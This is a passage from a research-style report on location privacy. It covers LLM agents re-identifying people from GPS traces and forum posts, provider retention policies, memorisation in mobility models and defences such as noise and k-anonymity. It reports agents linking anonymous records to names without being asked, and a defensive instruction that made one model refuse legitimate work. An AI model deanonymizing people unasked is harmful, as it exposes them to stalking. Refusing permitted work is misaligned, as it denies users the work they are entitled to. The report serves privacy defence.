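Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tried to link traces to names automatically with fixed rules. The data came from GPS receivers in the cars of 172 drivers, mostly Microsoft staff and their families, who each recorded at least two weeks of driving. Krumm estimated where each driver lived with simple rules, such as taking the last stop of the day. The best rule had a median error of 61 metres. The program then looked up the estimated position in an online phone book and took the nearest entry.

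The most successful rules correctly identified nine drivers by name (5.2%). Home addresses alone were easier to find, and the best rule with a commercial address service identified 22 correctly (12.8%).

The phone book caused many of the failures. When Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses, the phone book gave the right name for only 33% of them. It had no entry for 43% and a different name for 11%, and the remaining 13% lived in buildings with several homes. Even if the program had identified every home correctly, it would have named only about 57 drivers. It could not try a second directory or an employer's website, as an analyst could have.

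The program also could not distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. If it returned a name for every driver, about 19 in 20 would be wrong, and an attacker would have to check each one by hand.

### Forty-three volunteers in Switzerland

Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, gave the task to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Forty-three people in Switzerland agreed to let the researchers use their home and work addresses. The researchers simulated three weeks of phone positions around each person's real home and workplace instead of recording anyone's movements. They included errors and gaps like those in a real broker's dataset and added invented leisure stops. The agents received only these positions. They could search public sources but could not use fake profiles or other deception.

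The system first estimates where the person lives and works. It then looks for the home address and checks an official Swiss register to see whether the building contains one household or several. Finally, it looks for people connected with these places and tries to confirm the best candidate independently. It stops whenever the evidence is too weak, so it can return a name, a household or no answer.

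To score the results, the researchers searched the web themselves and judged how far public sources could identify each participant. The table compares their judgement with the system's answers.

| What public sources could support | System gave a name | System gave a household | System gave no answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Only a household | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
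| Neither | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

The system correctly named 18 of the 25 people who could be named (72%), or 18 of all 43 (42%). It gave 19 names, one of which was wrong. For two of the people it failed to name, it found the right household and therefore at least the right surname. For two others, it found the right name but rejected it because it could not confirm the workplace or because the building contained several homes.

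Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes. The whole test cost about $96, or a little over $5 per correct name. With four attempts running at a time, the test finished within a day.

Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, but the two figures have different denominators. Krumm's figure is a share of all drivers, so it should be compared with Thees and colleagues' 42%. Among the drivers who could have been found in the phone book, Krumm's program identified about 16%, which is the figure to compare with 72%. The improvement is large either way, but part of it may come from easier data. The simulated positions clustered around the true home, whereas some of Krumm's drivers may have parked some distance from home.

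### What the Swiss test leaves open

With only 43 participants, the results are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are about 28% to 57% for the overall success rate and about 75% to 99% for the share of names that were correct. The volunteers were also a convenience sample. Thirty-three appeared by name on a company website and 19 in a public residential register, and the system named people in the register more readily. It would probably do worse in a country without good public registers.

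The researchers ran the system only once on each trace, so they could not measure how consistent its answers were. They also had no human analyst work on the same traces, so their view that the system is cheaper than a person is plausible but untested. A much larger attack might also run into directory websites' limits on automated searches, which a test of 43 people would be unlikely to trigger.

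Real traces could be harder or easier to link to a name than the simulated ones. Real GPS data may be noisier, and even a small error can point the system to the wrong address. In one case it inferred the wrong house number and chose the wrong household. But the leisure stops in this test were invented, so they could only mislead the agents, whereas a real trace might include weekly visits to a club that publishes its members' names, which could help identify the person.

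### The same approach on text and tables

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an agent to identify people from their online posts in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They tested it on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web access then used the summaries to name 226 of the users correctly (67%), and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

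Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their real names are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. They also tested their agent on interviews that Anthropic had published with some details redacted. The agent identified 9 of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, although the researchers had to judge by hand whether the matches were right. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had already linked 6 of 24 interviews from the same collection to published work, each for less than $0.50 and in about four minutes.

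Lermen and colleagues argue that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator would, but at a lower cost. The Swiss results fit this argument, because the agents did not correctly name anyone whom the researchers had judged impossible to name.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used data that looks more like a location trace. One test used Netflix film ratings, where each record lists films, scores and dates. The agent received a few of one user's ratings, with some scores changed and dates shifted by up to three weeks, and had to find that user among 1,000. With two ratings, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, and one using Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time. A matching method that experts had designed for this dataset succeeded 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% with a looser date setting. With eight ratings, every method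 scored above 97%.

An agent adds little to conventional matching when the records are tidy and overlap a lot. It probably also adds little for someone who already has exact points from a location trace. Agents are more useful when the outside information is scattered across websites.

### When nobody asks for a name

Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents identify people without being asked to. They generated pairs of ten-row tables, one with identified people and one with anonymous records. Exactly one person appeared in both. In 20 of the pairs, the tables shared information about times and places, such as when someone started work or entered a restricted area.

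When the researchers asked only for an ordinary analysis of these 20 pairs, Claude 4.5 still linked the person in 14 and GPT-5 in 5. When they asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, Claude 4.5 linked 17 and GPT-5 linked 18. When they asked GPT-5 to find a specific person, its score fell to 13 because it refused five requests. Ko and colleagues suggest that a named target combined with places and times looks like surveillance, which safety training teaches models to avoid.

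Tables of ten rows are very easy to search, so this experiment is better evidence of whether agents will link a trace to a name than of how well they would search a million traces. The result matters for forecasting because a company may give the same agent both a location log and customer records. An agent that links the two while preparing a forecast could write a customer's name into its output, even though the forecaster had removed the name from the trace.

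### What carries over to location data

In text experiments, deleting only the obvious identifiers can do little to prevent identification. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews based on public facts about real people. They took 143 in which at least one of their systems had already identified the person, and used standard software to mask names and similar terms. At least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of these. A description of someone's role and project was often enough to identify them.

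In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) studied 53 real interviews that an agent had been able to identify. Standard masking left 26 to 40 of them identifiable, depending on the attacking model, while a method that also rewrote the revealing context left at most seven. In a location trace, the home and workplace are the revealing context. Deleting a venue ID but keeping the coordinates leaves that context in place, like masking an employer's name but keeping a description that fits only one company.

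A trace may give an agent only one good detail to search for, the home address, whereas an interview may contain dozens. In Wen and Li's tests on interviews, finding the right person was harder than recognizing them. Even the best system got the right person into its search results for only 53.3% of the interviews, but once the person appeared there, the systems named them 91.2% of the time.

The share of correct names also depends on how many people public sources can identify at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for matching online accounts that also works here:

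$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi M + (1-\pi)F}$$

Precision is the share of the system's names that are correct, and π is the share of people who are identifiable from public sources. Among those people, the system names a share *T* correctly and a share *M* incorrectly. Among everyone else, it still names a share *F*.

In the Swiss test, π was 25/43, *T* was 18/25, *M* was 0 and *F* was 1/18, which gives the observed precision of 95%. If public sources could name only one person in ten and the other rates stayed the same, precision would fall to 59%. The 59% is rough because *F* is based on a single mistake, but it suggests that in a country with poor directories, the system might attach many people's clinic visits to the wrong name.

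### What a few dollars can buy

Naming everyone in a large dataset is still expensive. Thees and colleagues mention a broker's dataset, examined by journalists, that covered 12 million American phones. At $2.24 per attempt, running the system on all of them would cost about $27 million. But a stalker or blackmailer needs only a few names, and could first pick out the traces that include visits to a parliament or a particular clinic. European data protection law asks whether identification is reasonably likely, so a lower cost can affect whether a trace stripped of identifiers counts as personal data.

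An attacker can also start with a name. The agent in *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a few facts about a person, typically their full name and affiliation, and compiles a profile from public sources. It took less than ten minutes and $3 per person, and over 90% of the facts it found were accurate. Someone with a stolen log could use the workplace and neighbourhood in such a profile to search for the person's trace, which would be much cheaper than identifying the person behind every trace in the log.

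Model providers can make these attacks harder, but only on their own services. Ko and colleagues added an instruction not to link anonymous records to people. When the request named a target, the instruction cut GPT-5's success rate from 85% to 2% and Claude 4.5's from 98% to 3%. It also made Claude 4.5 refuse legitimate work, lowering its task-completion score from 0.99 to 0.45. An attacker would leave the instruction out, and could avoid the provider's safeguards altogether by running a downloadable model. In Wen and Li's tests, two such models were among the five best systems.

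### Which versions would stop such an agent

Thees and colleagues tested only traces with full coordinates, so the following points about versions A to D are inferred rather than measured. Suppose each version also lists the school worker's nights at home, as a real prompt often would.

Deleting the venue IDs, as in Version B, would hardly slow the agent down, because the Swiss system starts from coordinates and doesn't need them. Most private homes aren't in a place database, so the home probably had no venue ID to delete.

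Leaving the nights out of version B would help more. Without a home address, the Swiss system would probably stop before it looked for names. A different agent could start from the school's staff page and check which teachers also appear on the church's website or in the swimming club's results. This would take longer and fail more often, but the example week includes several real places the agent could check.

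Blurring the coordinates works only if the blur is large. Krumm's program still found some home addresses until the positions were rounded to a 5 km grid, or until all points within 2 km of the home were deleted. Golle and Partridge warn that even those distances may not be enough against an attacker who also uses the workplace's location.

Version C would probably stop an agent that has only web access from naming the person. The home becomes a place label with the category "residence", so the agent has no address to look up. The prompt still shows that someone works at a school and swims on Tuesdays, but not in which city. If the prompt also contains distances between the places, the agent may be able to work out where they are on a map and then find the address.

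Version C offers much less protection against an attacker who has a second record that includes names. If the swimming-club member can see the pool's booking list, an agent could compare its times with the swims in a leaked log, much as the agents in Ko and colleagues' experiment matched working hours with door entries. The agent could then use the school's timetable to choose between the remaining candidates.

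Version D should stop the agent even then, at least for this person, because even a very capable model can't pick one person out of about 180 with matching weeks. The agent would either give no answer or guess, and a guess would probably name the wrong person. The night nurse has only four or five matches, so an agent with a hospital's staff list might still find the right name.

These estimates cover only the trace. If someone asks a chatbot for a forecast during a longer conversation, the rest of the conversation may identify them. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, with names and email addresses masked. The agent correctly named one member by combining clues about affiliation, research topic, rough location and the timing of events. Reducing the trace to version D would leave all of those clues in the conversation.

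## Storage and memorisation after the data reaches a model

An agent can search a location trace only while someone still has a copy. When a forecaster sends the school worker's week of location data to a model provider, the provider usually keeps a copy in its logs for some weeks. If anyone trains a model on those logs, the model may also retain parts of the trace, with no set date for their deletion.

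### How long providers keep a prompt

Forecasters usually send prompts through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another company's model. OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect misuse, and trains on them only if the customer opts in, according to its *Your data*. Anthropic also deletes them within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* Google keeps Gemini API prompts for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google does not use paying customers' prompts to improve its products.

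OpenAI and Anthropic may keep data longer than these periods if the law requires it or if they need it to deal with misuse. Anthropic can keep a prompt for up to two years if its automated checks flag it. Most forecasting prompts should pass these checks, but a request to predict where one named person will be tonight could look like stalking.

Thirty days of logs can cover more than 30 days of someone's movements, because each prompt contains a history. If a forecaster sends one prompt a day with six days of history in each, the log covers about 36 days, or about 61 days with Google's retention period. That is long enough to add to the privacy risk. In the Singapore study, Kondor and colleagues estimated that they could match about four times as many users with a month of data as with a week.

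Some features also store data for longer than the standard period. OpenAI keeps uploaded files, batch jobs and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them. A forecaster who uploads a whole city's traces for overnight processing and forgets to delete the file may therefore leave them with OpenAI for years.

### What zero retention leaves out

Business customers can ask for "zero data retention". OpenAI must approve each customer for this arrangement, which keeps their prompts and answers out of its misuse logs. Features such as batch jobs still store data, and the arrangement doesn't bind other companies whose tools the model calls. OpenAI may also exclude particular models from the arrangement for particular customers, after notifying them in writing.

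Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts to its Mythos-class models, which are among its most capable, for 30 days. This applies even to customers who otherwise have zero retention and to those who reach the models through another company's cloud. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its systems can detect some attacks only by comparing many prompts. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. Approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, such as when an automated check flags one, and the system records every access.

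If a customer of Google's cloud service lets the model use Google Search, Google stores search queries derived from the prompt for up to three days, and the customer can't turn this off, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Earlier in 2026, Google's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* gave a period of 30 days and listed prompts among the stored data. The stored queries aren't linked to a customer, but a search for a particular clinic's Thursday opening hours reveals a detail that the forecaster may have removed from the log.

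### Consumer chatbots

Someone who pastes their own location history into a chatbot is usually on a consumer plan, where the user's settings affect how long the data is kept and whether it is used for training. Anthropic removes a conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep the data for up to five years in a "de-identified format" (*How long do you store my data?*). Turning the setting off later stops future training but does not remove the data from models already trained on it. OpenAI also trains on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out.

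Google's Gemini app deletes activity after 18 months by default, but users can change this to 3 or 36 months or turn automatic deletion off. Under its March 2025 privacy notice, Google kept conversations for up to 72 hours even when the user had turned activity storage off. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes the same 72-hour window in 2026. The May 2026 notice adds that Google may still use such conversations for safety purposes, with help from human reviewers.

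The 2025 notice also said that Google kept conversations seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Google stored these conversations, and related data such as location, separately from the user's account. This separation removes a direct identifier, but it gives little protection to a conversation that contains version B of the school worker's week, because the coordinates are still in the text.

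### When a court overrides the deletion date

A court or other authority can override the retention period a company promises. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erases deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, but the order applied even to conversations that users had deliberately deleted. It did not affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

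OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The general duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to retain the data it had already saved under the order and keep preserving data from certain accounts the news publishers had identified.

The court also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Most of those conversations presumably don't involve anyone's movements, but software that looks for names, email addresses and phone numbers could easily miss a list of latitudes and longitudes. A forecaster who removes coordinates before sending a prompt doesn't have to rely on someone else to find them later.

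### Reading a trace and learning from it

Reading a trace in a prompt doesn't change a language model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The trace influences the answer to that prompt and afterwards matters only as a stored record. Another user can't later extract the trace from the same model unless the service passes stored conversations back to it.

Training changes a model's weights. A model trained on many traces is meant to learn general patterns, such as offices emptying at five o'clock, but it may also memorise where a particular person goes. The two are fairly easy to tell apart in text, because a model doesn't need to store a stranger's phone number to work well. They are harder to separate in movement data, because private details about where someone goes often improve the forecast.

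Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, measured this in models trained specifically to forecast movements. They distinguished three kinds of memorisation:

- In location memorisation, the model retains the actual places in a trace, when it needed to learn only the pattern of movement between them.
- In anchor-pair memorisation, it retains the link between two important places, usually home and work.
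- In segment memorisation, it retains a short stretch of someone's day, such as a particular lunchtime round of errands.

The researchers detected memorisation by comparing each training trace with a reference set of similar traces that the model was not trained on. For location memorisation, the reference traces came from people who moved in a similar pattern through other places. A model that had learned only the pattern should assign the training trace about the same likelihood as the reference traces.

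The researchers ranked the traces by how likely the model found them, with 1 as the most likely. If *R* is the reference set and *r* is the training trace's rank, then

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 r \qquad\qquad \text{preference} = \frac{r}{|R|}$$

Suppose the training trace ranks fourth among 200 similar traces. Its exposure is 7.64 − 2 = 5.64, and its preference is 4/200 = 0.02. High exposure and low preference both indicate memorisation.

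Kouam and colleagues argue that exposure can't be compared fairly between people because it depends on the size of the reference set, so they introduced preference. But by their formulas, exposure is −log₂ of preference, so the two measures contain the same information on different scales. Both have a limit that depends on the size of the set. With 100 reference traces, exposure can't exceed 6.64 and preference can't fall below 0.01, however thoroughly the model has memorised someone's data.

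### How much the forecasting models memorised

The study used phone-network records from Shanghai and Shenzhen and the YJMob100K data from Nagoya. For each test, the researchers trained a model on 2,000 traces, each three days long and divided into half-hour intervals. The table gives the results for location memorisation in a simple neural network. "Top tenth" means the model assigned the training trace a higher probability than about 90% of similar traces.

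| Dataset | People | Places | Training traces in the top tenth | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 78,591 | 965 | 67% | 4.19 |
| Shanghai | 6,132 | 2,939 | 21.8% | 1.79 |
| YJMob100K | 99,610 | 30,785 | 88.9% | 5.64 |
| Expected without memorisation | | | 10% | 1 |

The network's error on unseen data was still falling when training ended, so it had not overfitted in the usual sense. A forecaster therefore can't rule out memorisation by checking the training curves.

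The YJMob100K result may overstate how much the model memorised about individuals. The 2,000 short training traces cover only some of the 30,785 cells, so many reference traces probably pass through cells that rarely appear in the training data. The model would assign those traces low probability even if it had memorised nothing about any individual. It also predicted the next place correctly only 18.2% of the time on this dataset. A commercial model trained on millions of traces would model movement across the whole city better and would probably memorise less about each person, but the study didn't test one.

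In Shenzhen, location memorisation was strongest, anchor-pair memorisation was moderate and segment memorisation was weak. The segment test was also the least likely to detect memorisation, because its alternatives were built from the same person's other movements. It could miss a model that had memorised all of someone's usual places.

The models memorised people with the most regular lives more than others. Memorisation rose with the time people spent stationary and with how often they returned to the same places. In Shenzhen, the tenth of people with the most regular routines mostly had preferences below 0.1. The risk of being singled out in a dataset, by contrast, is highest for people who go to unusual places, so someone whose routine is too ordinary to stand out in a log may still be easy for a model to memorise.

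Memorising more did not make the models more accurate. Of the seven models tested on the Shenzhen data, the most accurate predicted 92.7% of next places correctly and had a mean exposure of 2.49. The least accurate predicted 32.0% correctly and had the highest mean exposure, 5.07, although that model was very small. A company that trains its own prediction model may therefore be able to reduce memorisation by choosing a different design, without losing accuracy.

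### From memorised to extractable

A high exposure score doesn't mean that an attacker can retrieve the trace. Kouam and colleagues tested retrieval by giving a model the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a trace and searching its predictions for the rest of the three days. In Shanghai, more strongly memorised traces took fewer attempts to recover. In Shenzhen, the difference was smaller.

They also simulated an attacker who knows where someone lives and wants to find out where they work. Again, the memorised pairs were easier to recover in Shanghai, but in the other two datasets the difference was sometimes almost zero. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that memorised patterns "are easy to extract". The tests compare how hard different traces are to recover, so they don't measure how often an attacker would succeed against an ordinary person.

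The study excluded language models used zero-shot, meaning without training on the traces in question. Its results apply to a company that trains a forecaster on people's movements, but not to one that only puts a trace into a prompt, unless someone later trains on that prompt.

### Asking a venue recommender about its users

In *Where Have You Been?*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked models that recommend a user's next venue. They trained three such models on New York check-ins from Foursquare and from Gowalla, a similar service. After cleaning, the datasets covered 1,070 and 1,419 users respectively. The attacker could send queries about a chosen user and see the model's score for every venue.

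One attack aimed to identify a user's most visited venue. The researchers picked ten users and gave the model random starting places. The model's top answer was the user's most visited venue 32.5% of the time, although these venues made up only 18.7% of the ten users' records, so the model had in effect overlearned them. Another attack reconstructed sequences of visits from a known starting point.

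Both attacks did far better than random guessing, which would find the favourite venue about 0.04% of the time. This is a weak comparison, because any working recommender must do much better than chance at naming places its users like. Comparing the attacks with one that guesses the city's most popular venues would be more informative.

Membership inference is a more direct test of what a model retains. The attacker starts with a specific guess, such as that a certain user visited a certain clinic, and tests whether that visit was in the training data. Cai and colleagues trained 64 comparison models with the record and 64 without it, then checked which group the target model resembled more. The attack worked better for single venues than for whole sequences. It was also more effective for venues with few visitors, so a small specialist clinic would be more exposed than a large station.

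Here, unlike in Kouam and colleagues' study, unusual records were at greater risk. The two findings are compatible. A model learns a person's routine from repetition, while a visit to a rare venue is easier to detect because few other people's visits could have left the same trace. The sequence-reconstruction attack also worked best on users who had visited few different venues, which agrees with Kouam and colleagues' result for people with routine lives. Someone who goes to the same little-known place every week could be exposed in both ways.

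The attacks can still work after the owner has deleted the training data. If a company erases the check-ins when their retention period ends but keeps the model running, an employee could still query it about individual users. The employee needs only a user's code to look for that user's favourite venue. Reconstructing a sequence also requires a known starting point, and membership inference requires similar data to train the comparison models.

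Protecting the models made them much less accurate. Cai and colleagues added random noise during training to limit how much any single record could influence the result. With the Foursquare data, this reduced how often the right venue was among the model's top ten suggestions from 71% to 4.97%. The datasets were small, and noise does more damage when there are few records to average it out, so a large company might lose much less accuracy. Applying the noise only to selected information, such as home addresses, preserved more accuracy, but no defence stopped all the attacks while keeping the loss of accuracy small.

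### Whether language models had already seen the check-ins

A general-purpose language model could have learned location traces by accident, since researchers have posted copies of public check-in datasets across the web. Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2024), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Next Location Predictors*, looked for signs of this in the models they used for forecasting. They were mainly worried that the models might have already seen the locations they were asked to predict, but the test is also relevant to privacy.

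In one test, the models had to pick out a real row of the New York Foursquare data from among three altered copies, which had changes such as a different user number or a few different characters in the venue ID. The models could also answer "none". The best score was 9 out of 50, by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Picking one of the four rows at random would average 12.5, so the models showed no sign of recognising the data.

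Two other checks supported the same conclusion. The models forecast about as well on cyclist data from Ferrara, Italy, that had never been public. When they answered with venue IDs that were not in the prompt, the IDs had the right format but did not belong to any real venue.

This is reasonable evidence that those models had not memorised much of the dataset, though they may have memorised a little. A model that had memorised one row in ten and guessed the rest would average about 16 out of 50, which can't be reliably distinguished from chance in a quiz of this length. A row may also have been in the training data even if a model failed to identify it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might score higher on the same quiz.

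### What removing venue IDs changes

In a log without coordinates, a place label such as P3 keeps readers from looking up the venue, but a model trained on the log can still memorise the pattern of visits. It can learn that P3 follows P1 on Thursdays just as well as it can learn that V0946 follows V2071.

To exploit this, the attacker has to translate places into labels and labels back into places. Someone who knows where the school worker swims must find out which label stands for that pool before asking the model about it. If the model then answers "P3", the attacker must find out which clinic that is. As with a leaked log, this is easiest when all users share one set of labels. If the labels change with every request, the model has no stable code to associate with a place. If the training data includes coordinates, the attacker does not need to translate anything.

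The user ID also matters here, because Cai and colleagues' attacker asked about a particular user by entering that user's code. If the training data had no such codes, an attacker would have to describe the person through their movements, for example by entering a known home and workplace, and would again need to know the labels for both places.

Categories and times are readable as they are. Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on logs in the form of version C. The swimming-club member could describe someone who works at a school and swims on Tuesday at 18:35, then ask what that person does on Thursday. If the model answers "clinic, 17:30", it may have memorised that person's week or the week of one of the 300 other people who match, or the answer may be a plausible guess. She could not easily tell which. With version D, 60,000 other people match, so the answer would be even weaker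 evidence about the person she has in mind.

The forecaster has to make these changes before training, because deleting venue IDs from the logs afterwards does not change a model already trained on them. The owner would have to retrain the model on the stripped data or use one of the newer methods that try to remove the influence of particular records without retraining.

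## Protection by noise, grouping, aggregation and local processing

Instead of sending a sensitive field as it is or deleting it, a forecaster can blur people's records until they match, add random errors to positions, replace one person's trace with figures for a neighbourhood, or run the model on a computer it controls. These methods also have drawbacks, and some protect a single position much better than they protect a trace.

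### Making every trace match others

A dataset is *k*-anonymous if each record is identical to at least *k* − 1 others. For location data, the record is a person's whole trace, so at least *k* people must share every place and time in it. Exact matches are rare, so the data holder has to coarsen or delete points until the traces match.

The five-person dataset used earlier to explain unicity shows how much detail grouping can remove. To reach *k* = 2, the data holder must group the people and blur every point on which a group's members differ. Even the best grouping leaves only 5 of the 15 points exact. For example, the holder could group the three people who were at the school at 08:00 and the two who were at the office. Everyone's midday stop would then read "café or park" and everyone's evening stop "pool or market", which would not help a forecaster.

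*k*-anonymity is harder to reach with longer traces, because people can differ on every extra point. *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) studied a week of phone records from 100,000 people in a Chinese city. Their three most-used towers were enough to single out 67% of them, and their top five were enough for more than 95%. Those five towers accounted for 83% of the average person's records, so reaching *k*-anonymity would mean blurring most of each trace.

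The most unusual person determines *k* for the whole dataset. In version D, about 180 other people share the school worker's week, but only four or five share the night nurse's, so *k* can't exceed six. To raise *k*, the data holder would have to blur the nurse's week further or leave it out. Grouping alone also doesn't prevent attribute inference.

An app that sends prompts one at a time also can't tell how many people match a trace unless it can see everyone else's traces.

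### Shared scooters, where coarsening worked

Coarsening protects privacy much better when the attacker must first work out which records belong together. Shared-scooter operators publish live feeds of vehicles available to rent. The feeds contain nothing about riders, and the rules require a new vehicle ID after every trip. But the feeds give positions to six decimal places, times to the second and remaining battery range to the metre.

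Das and Nicklas (2026) showed in *Precision Leads Recalling You! Improved Location Privacy for Shared Mobility Services* that these precise fields can be used to recognize a scooter without its ID. A scooter disappears from the feed when someone rents it. The attack then looks for a scooter that appears later within riding distance, with its battery range reduced by a plausible amount. The match gives the start and end of the trip.

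The test used a month of data from Brussels, where some scooters had kept their old IDs by mistake, so the attack's results could be checked. The paper reports that the attack linked 82.91% of trips, but its counts, 85,575 out of 135,697, give 63%.

Das and Nicklas then rounded the coordinates to about 110 metres, reduced the times to parts of the day and rounded down the battery range. This cut the share of scooters with a unique combination of the three fields from 99.98% to 8.5%, and the attack's success rate from 83% to 3%. They conclude that generalising or removing quasi-identifiers can prevent up to 97% of attacks, although this test covered only generalisation.

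The method worked because the feed consisted of separate sightings that an attacker could link only through the precise fields. Once many scooters looked alike in the data, the attacker could no longer tell which one had moved. A scooter also passes from rider to rider, so it has no home or weekly routine that could identify it. But a forecasting prompt lists one person's stays together, so coarsening makes each stay less precise but leaves the stays linked.

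The 3% may also understate the risk from a determined attacker, because Das and Nicklas ran the same attack before and after coarsening. Someone who checks the feed every six minutes knows roughly when a scooter disappeared, even if the timestamp is only "morning", and an attack designed for the coarser data could use that. In a separate test, limiting each user to one query every 30 minutes still left 24% of trips vulnerable to the attack. Das and Nicklas also tried *k*-anonymity with *k* = 3, but rejected it because it removed 38% of the data.

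### Random noise around a position

Geo-indistinguishability is a formal standard for adding noise to a position. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, wanted a user to be able to search for nearby restaurants without revealing exactly where they were. Let $K(x)(Z)$ be the probability that the method reports a point in area *Z* when the person is really at *x*. The method meets the standard if, for every area *Z* and every pair of places *x* and *x′*,

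$$K(x)(Z) \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\, K(x')(Z)$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two places and a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose ε is ln 4 per 200 metres. Any report is then at most four times as likely from one place as from another 200 metres away. The limit rises to 16 times at 400 metres and 1,024 times at a kilometre. The report can therefore reveal which part of the city someone is in while leaving the street uncertain.

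To meet the standard, the software picks a random direction and a random distance *r* with probability density $\varepsilon^2 r e^{-\varepsilon r}$. The average distance is 2/ε, which here is 400/ln 4, or about 290 metres. About 95% of reports fall within 690 metres of the true position.

This protects a single report well, but it fails if the software adds fresh noise every time the person is at home, because averaging the reports cancels out errors in different directions. The typical error of one report along each axis is √3/ε, or 250 metres. Averaging 100 independent reports divides this by √100, to 25 metres. The estimated location is then about 30 metres from the true home on average, which is close enough to narrow the search to a few houses.

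Overlapping prompts would speed this up. If a forecaster sends one prompt a day with six nights of history and draws new noise for every night in every prompt, the log contains 100 noisy versions of the home location after 17 days.

The formal guarantee also weakens as reports accumulate. Andrés and colleagues show that *n* independent reports together satisfy the standard only with *n* times the original ε. After 100 reports, the guarantee allows the probability of the same set of reports to differ by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, between two places only 20 metres apart. To keep the original guarantee over all 100 reports, the software would have to move each report by an average of 29 kilometres.

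A better approach is to draw the noise once for each place and reuse the result. The attacker then has only one noisy version of the home, however often the person sleeps there. The fixed point still reveals every return to the same place, as a place label would, and a week with five different places still uses five times the original ε. Andrés and colleagues expect that adding noise to a set of positions as a whole could do better than adding it to each position separately.

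The noise also makes the data less useful, since a point 290 metres off will usually match the wrong venue. For the restaurant search, Andrés and colleagues compensate by requesting more results than the user needs. To cover everything within 300 metres of the true position 95% of the time, the phone requests restaurants within 990 metres of the noisy position and discards the extra results itself. A forecaster could similarly send a longer list of candidates and filter the answer locally, though this would lengthen the prompt.

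### What a map of venues adds

*Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) notes that no useful method, including adding noise, can keep the leak small regardless of what an attacker already knows. Andrés and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that a user is at an airport but not which one. Any useful report reveals the city, and therefore the airport.

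*Can Knowledge of Demographics and Privacy Parameters Break Location Privacy?* (Schneider, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker. The attacker received one noisy position at a time, drew a circle around it, looked up the venues inside on OpenStreetMap and chose the most likely one. The study used 55,650 synthetic visits in New York and the home addresses of registered voters in North Carolina.

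The table shows how often an attacker who knew the venues, people's typical habits, some demographic details and the value of ε found the right place. The noise moves a location by an average of 2/ε.

| ε per metre | Average displacement | Right place, New York | Right place, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 400 m | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 200 m | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 40 m | 27% | 14% |
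| 0.1 | 20 m | 42% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 4 m | 77% | 97% |

The worked case above has an ε of about 0.007 per metre, so an attacker would find the right venue roughly 2% to 5% of the time in New York. With an ε of 0.1, the study's best attacks succeeded almost half the time. The true displacements may have been smaller than the table suggests, because the paper prints the noise formula for a line instead of the one for a plane.

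Knowing the type of noise hardly helped the attacker, but knowing ε did, because it showed how far to search. Schneider and colleagues therefore advise keeping ε secret. Secrecy is a weak defence if ε is written into an app that anyone can inspect, and the spread of repeated reports from one place would also reveal it. Demographic details did not help the attacker overall. Rural places were easier to identify than urban ones because they had fewer venues nearby.

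The New York results probably favour the attacker, who learned people's habits from the same time-use survey that the researchers used to generate the synthetic visits. But the attacker saw only one position per person, and a trace would provide more information.

A prompt may also give the venue's category, which this attacker had to guess, along with the noisy position. The invented city from earlier has 300 clinics and 30 pools spread over 400 square kilometres. With the noise from the worked case, a circle of radius 690 metres around the reported point contains the true clinic 95% of the time and, on average, only about one other clinic. For a pool, the circle would contain a second one only about one time in ten. Noise of this size therefore gives little protection to a prompt that keeps fine categories.

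### Differential privacy for a whole trace

Differential privacy protects people whose data goes into a published result, such as a table of visitor numbers. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's trace. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

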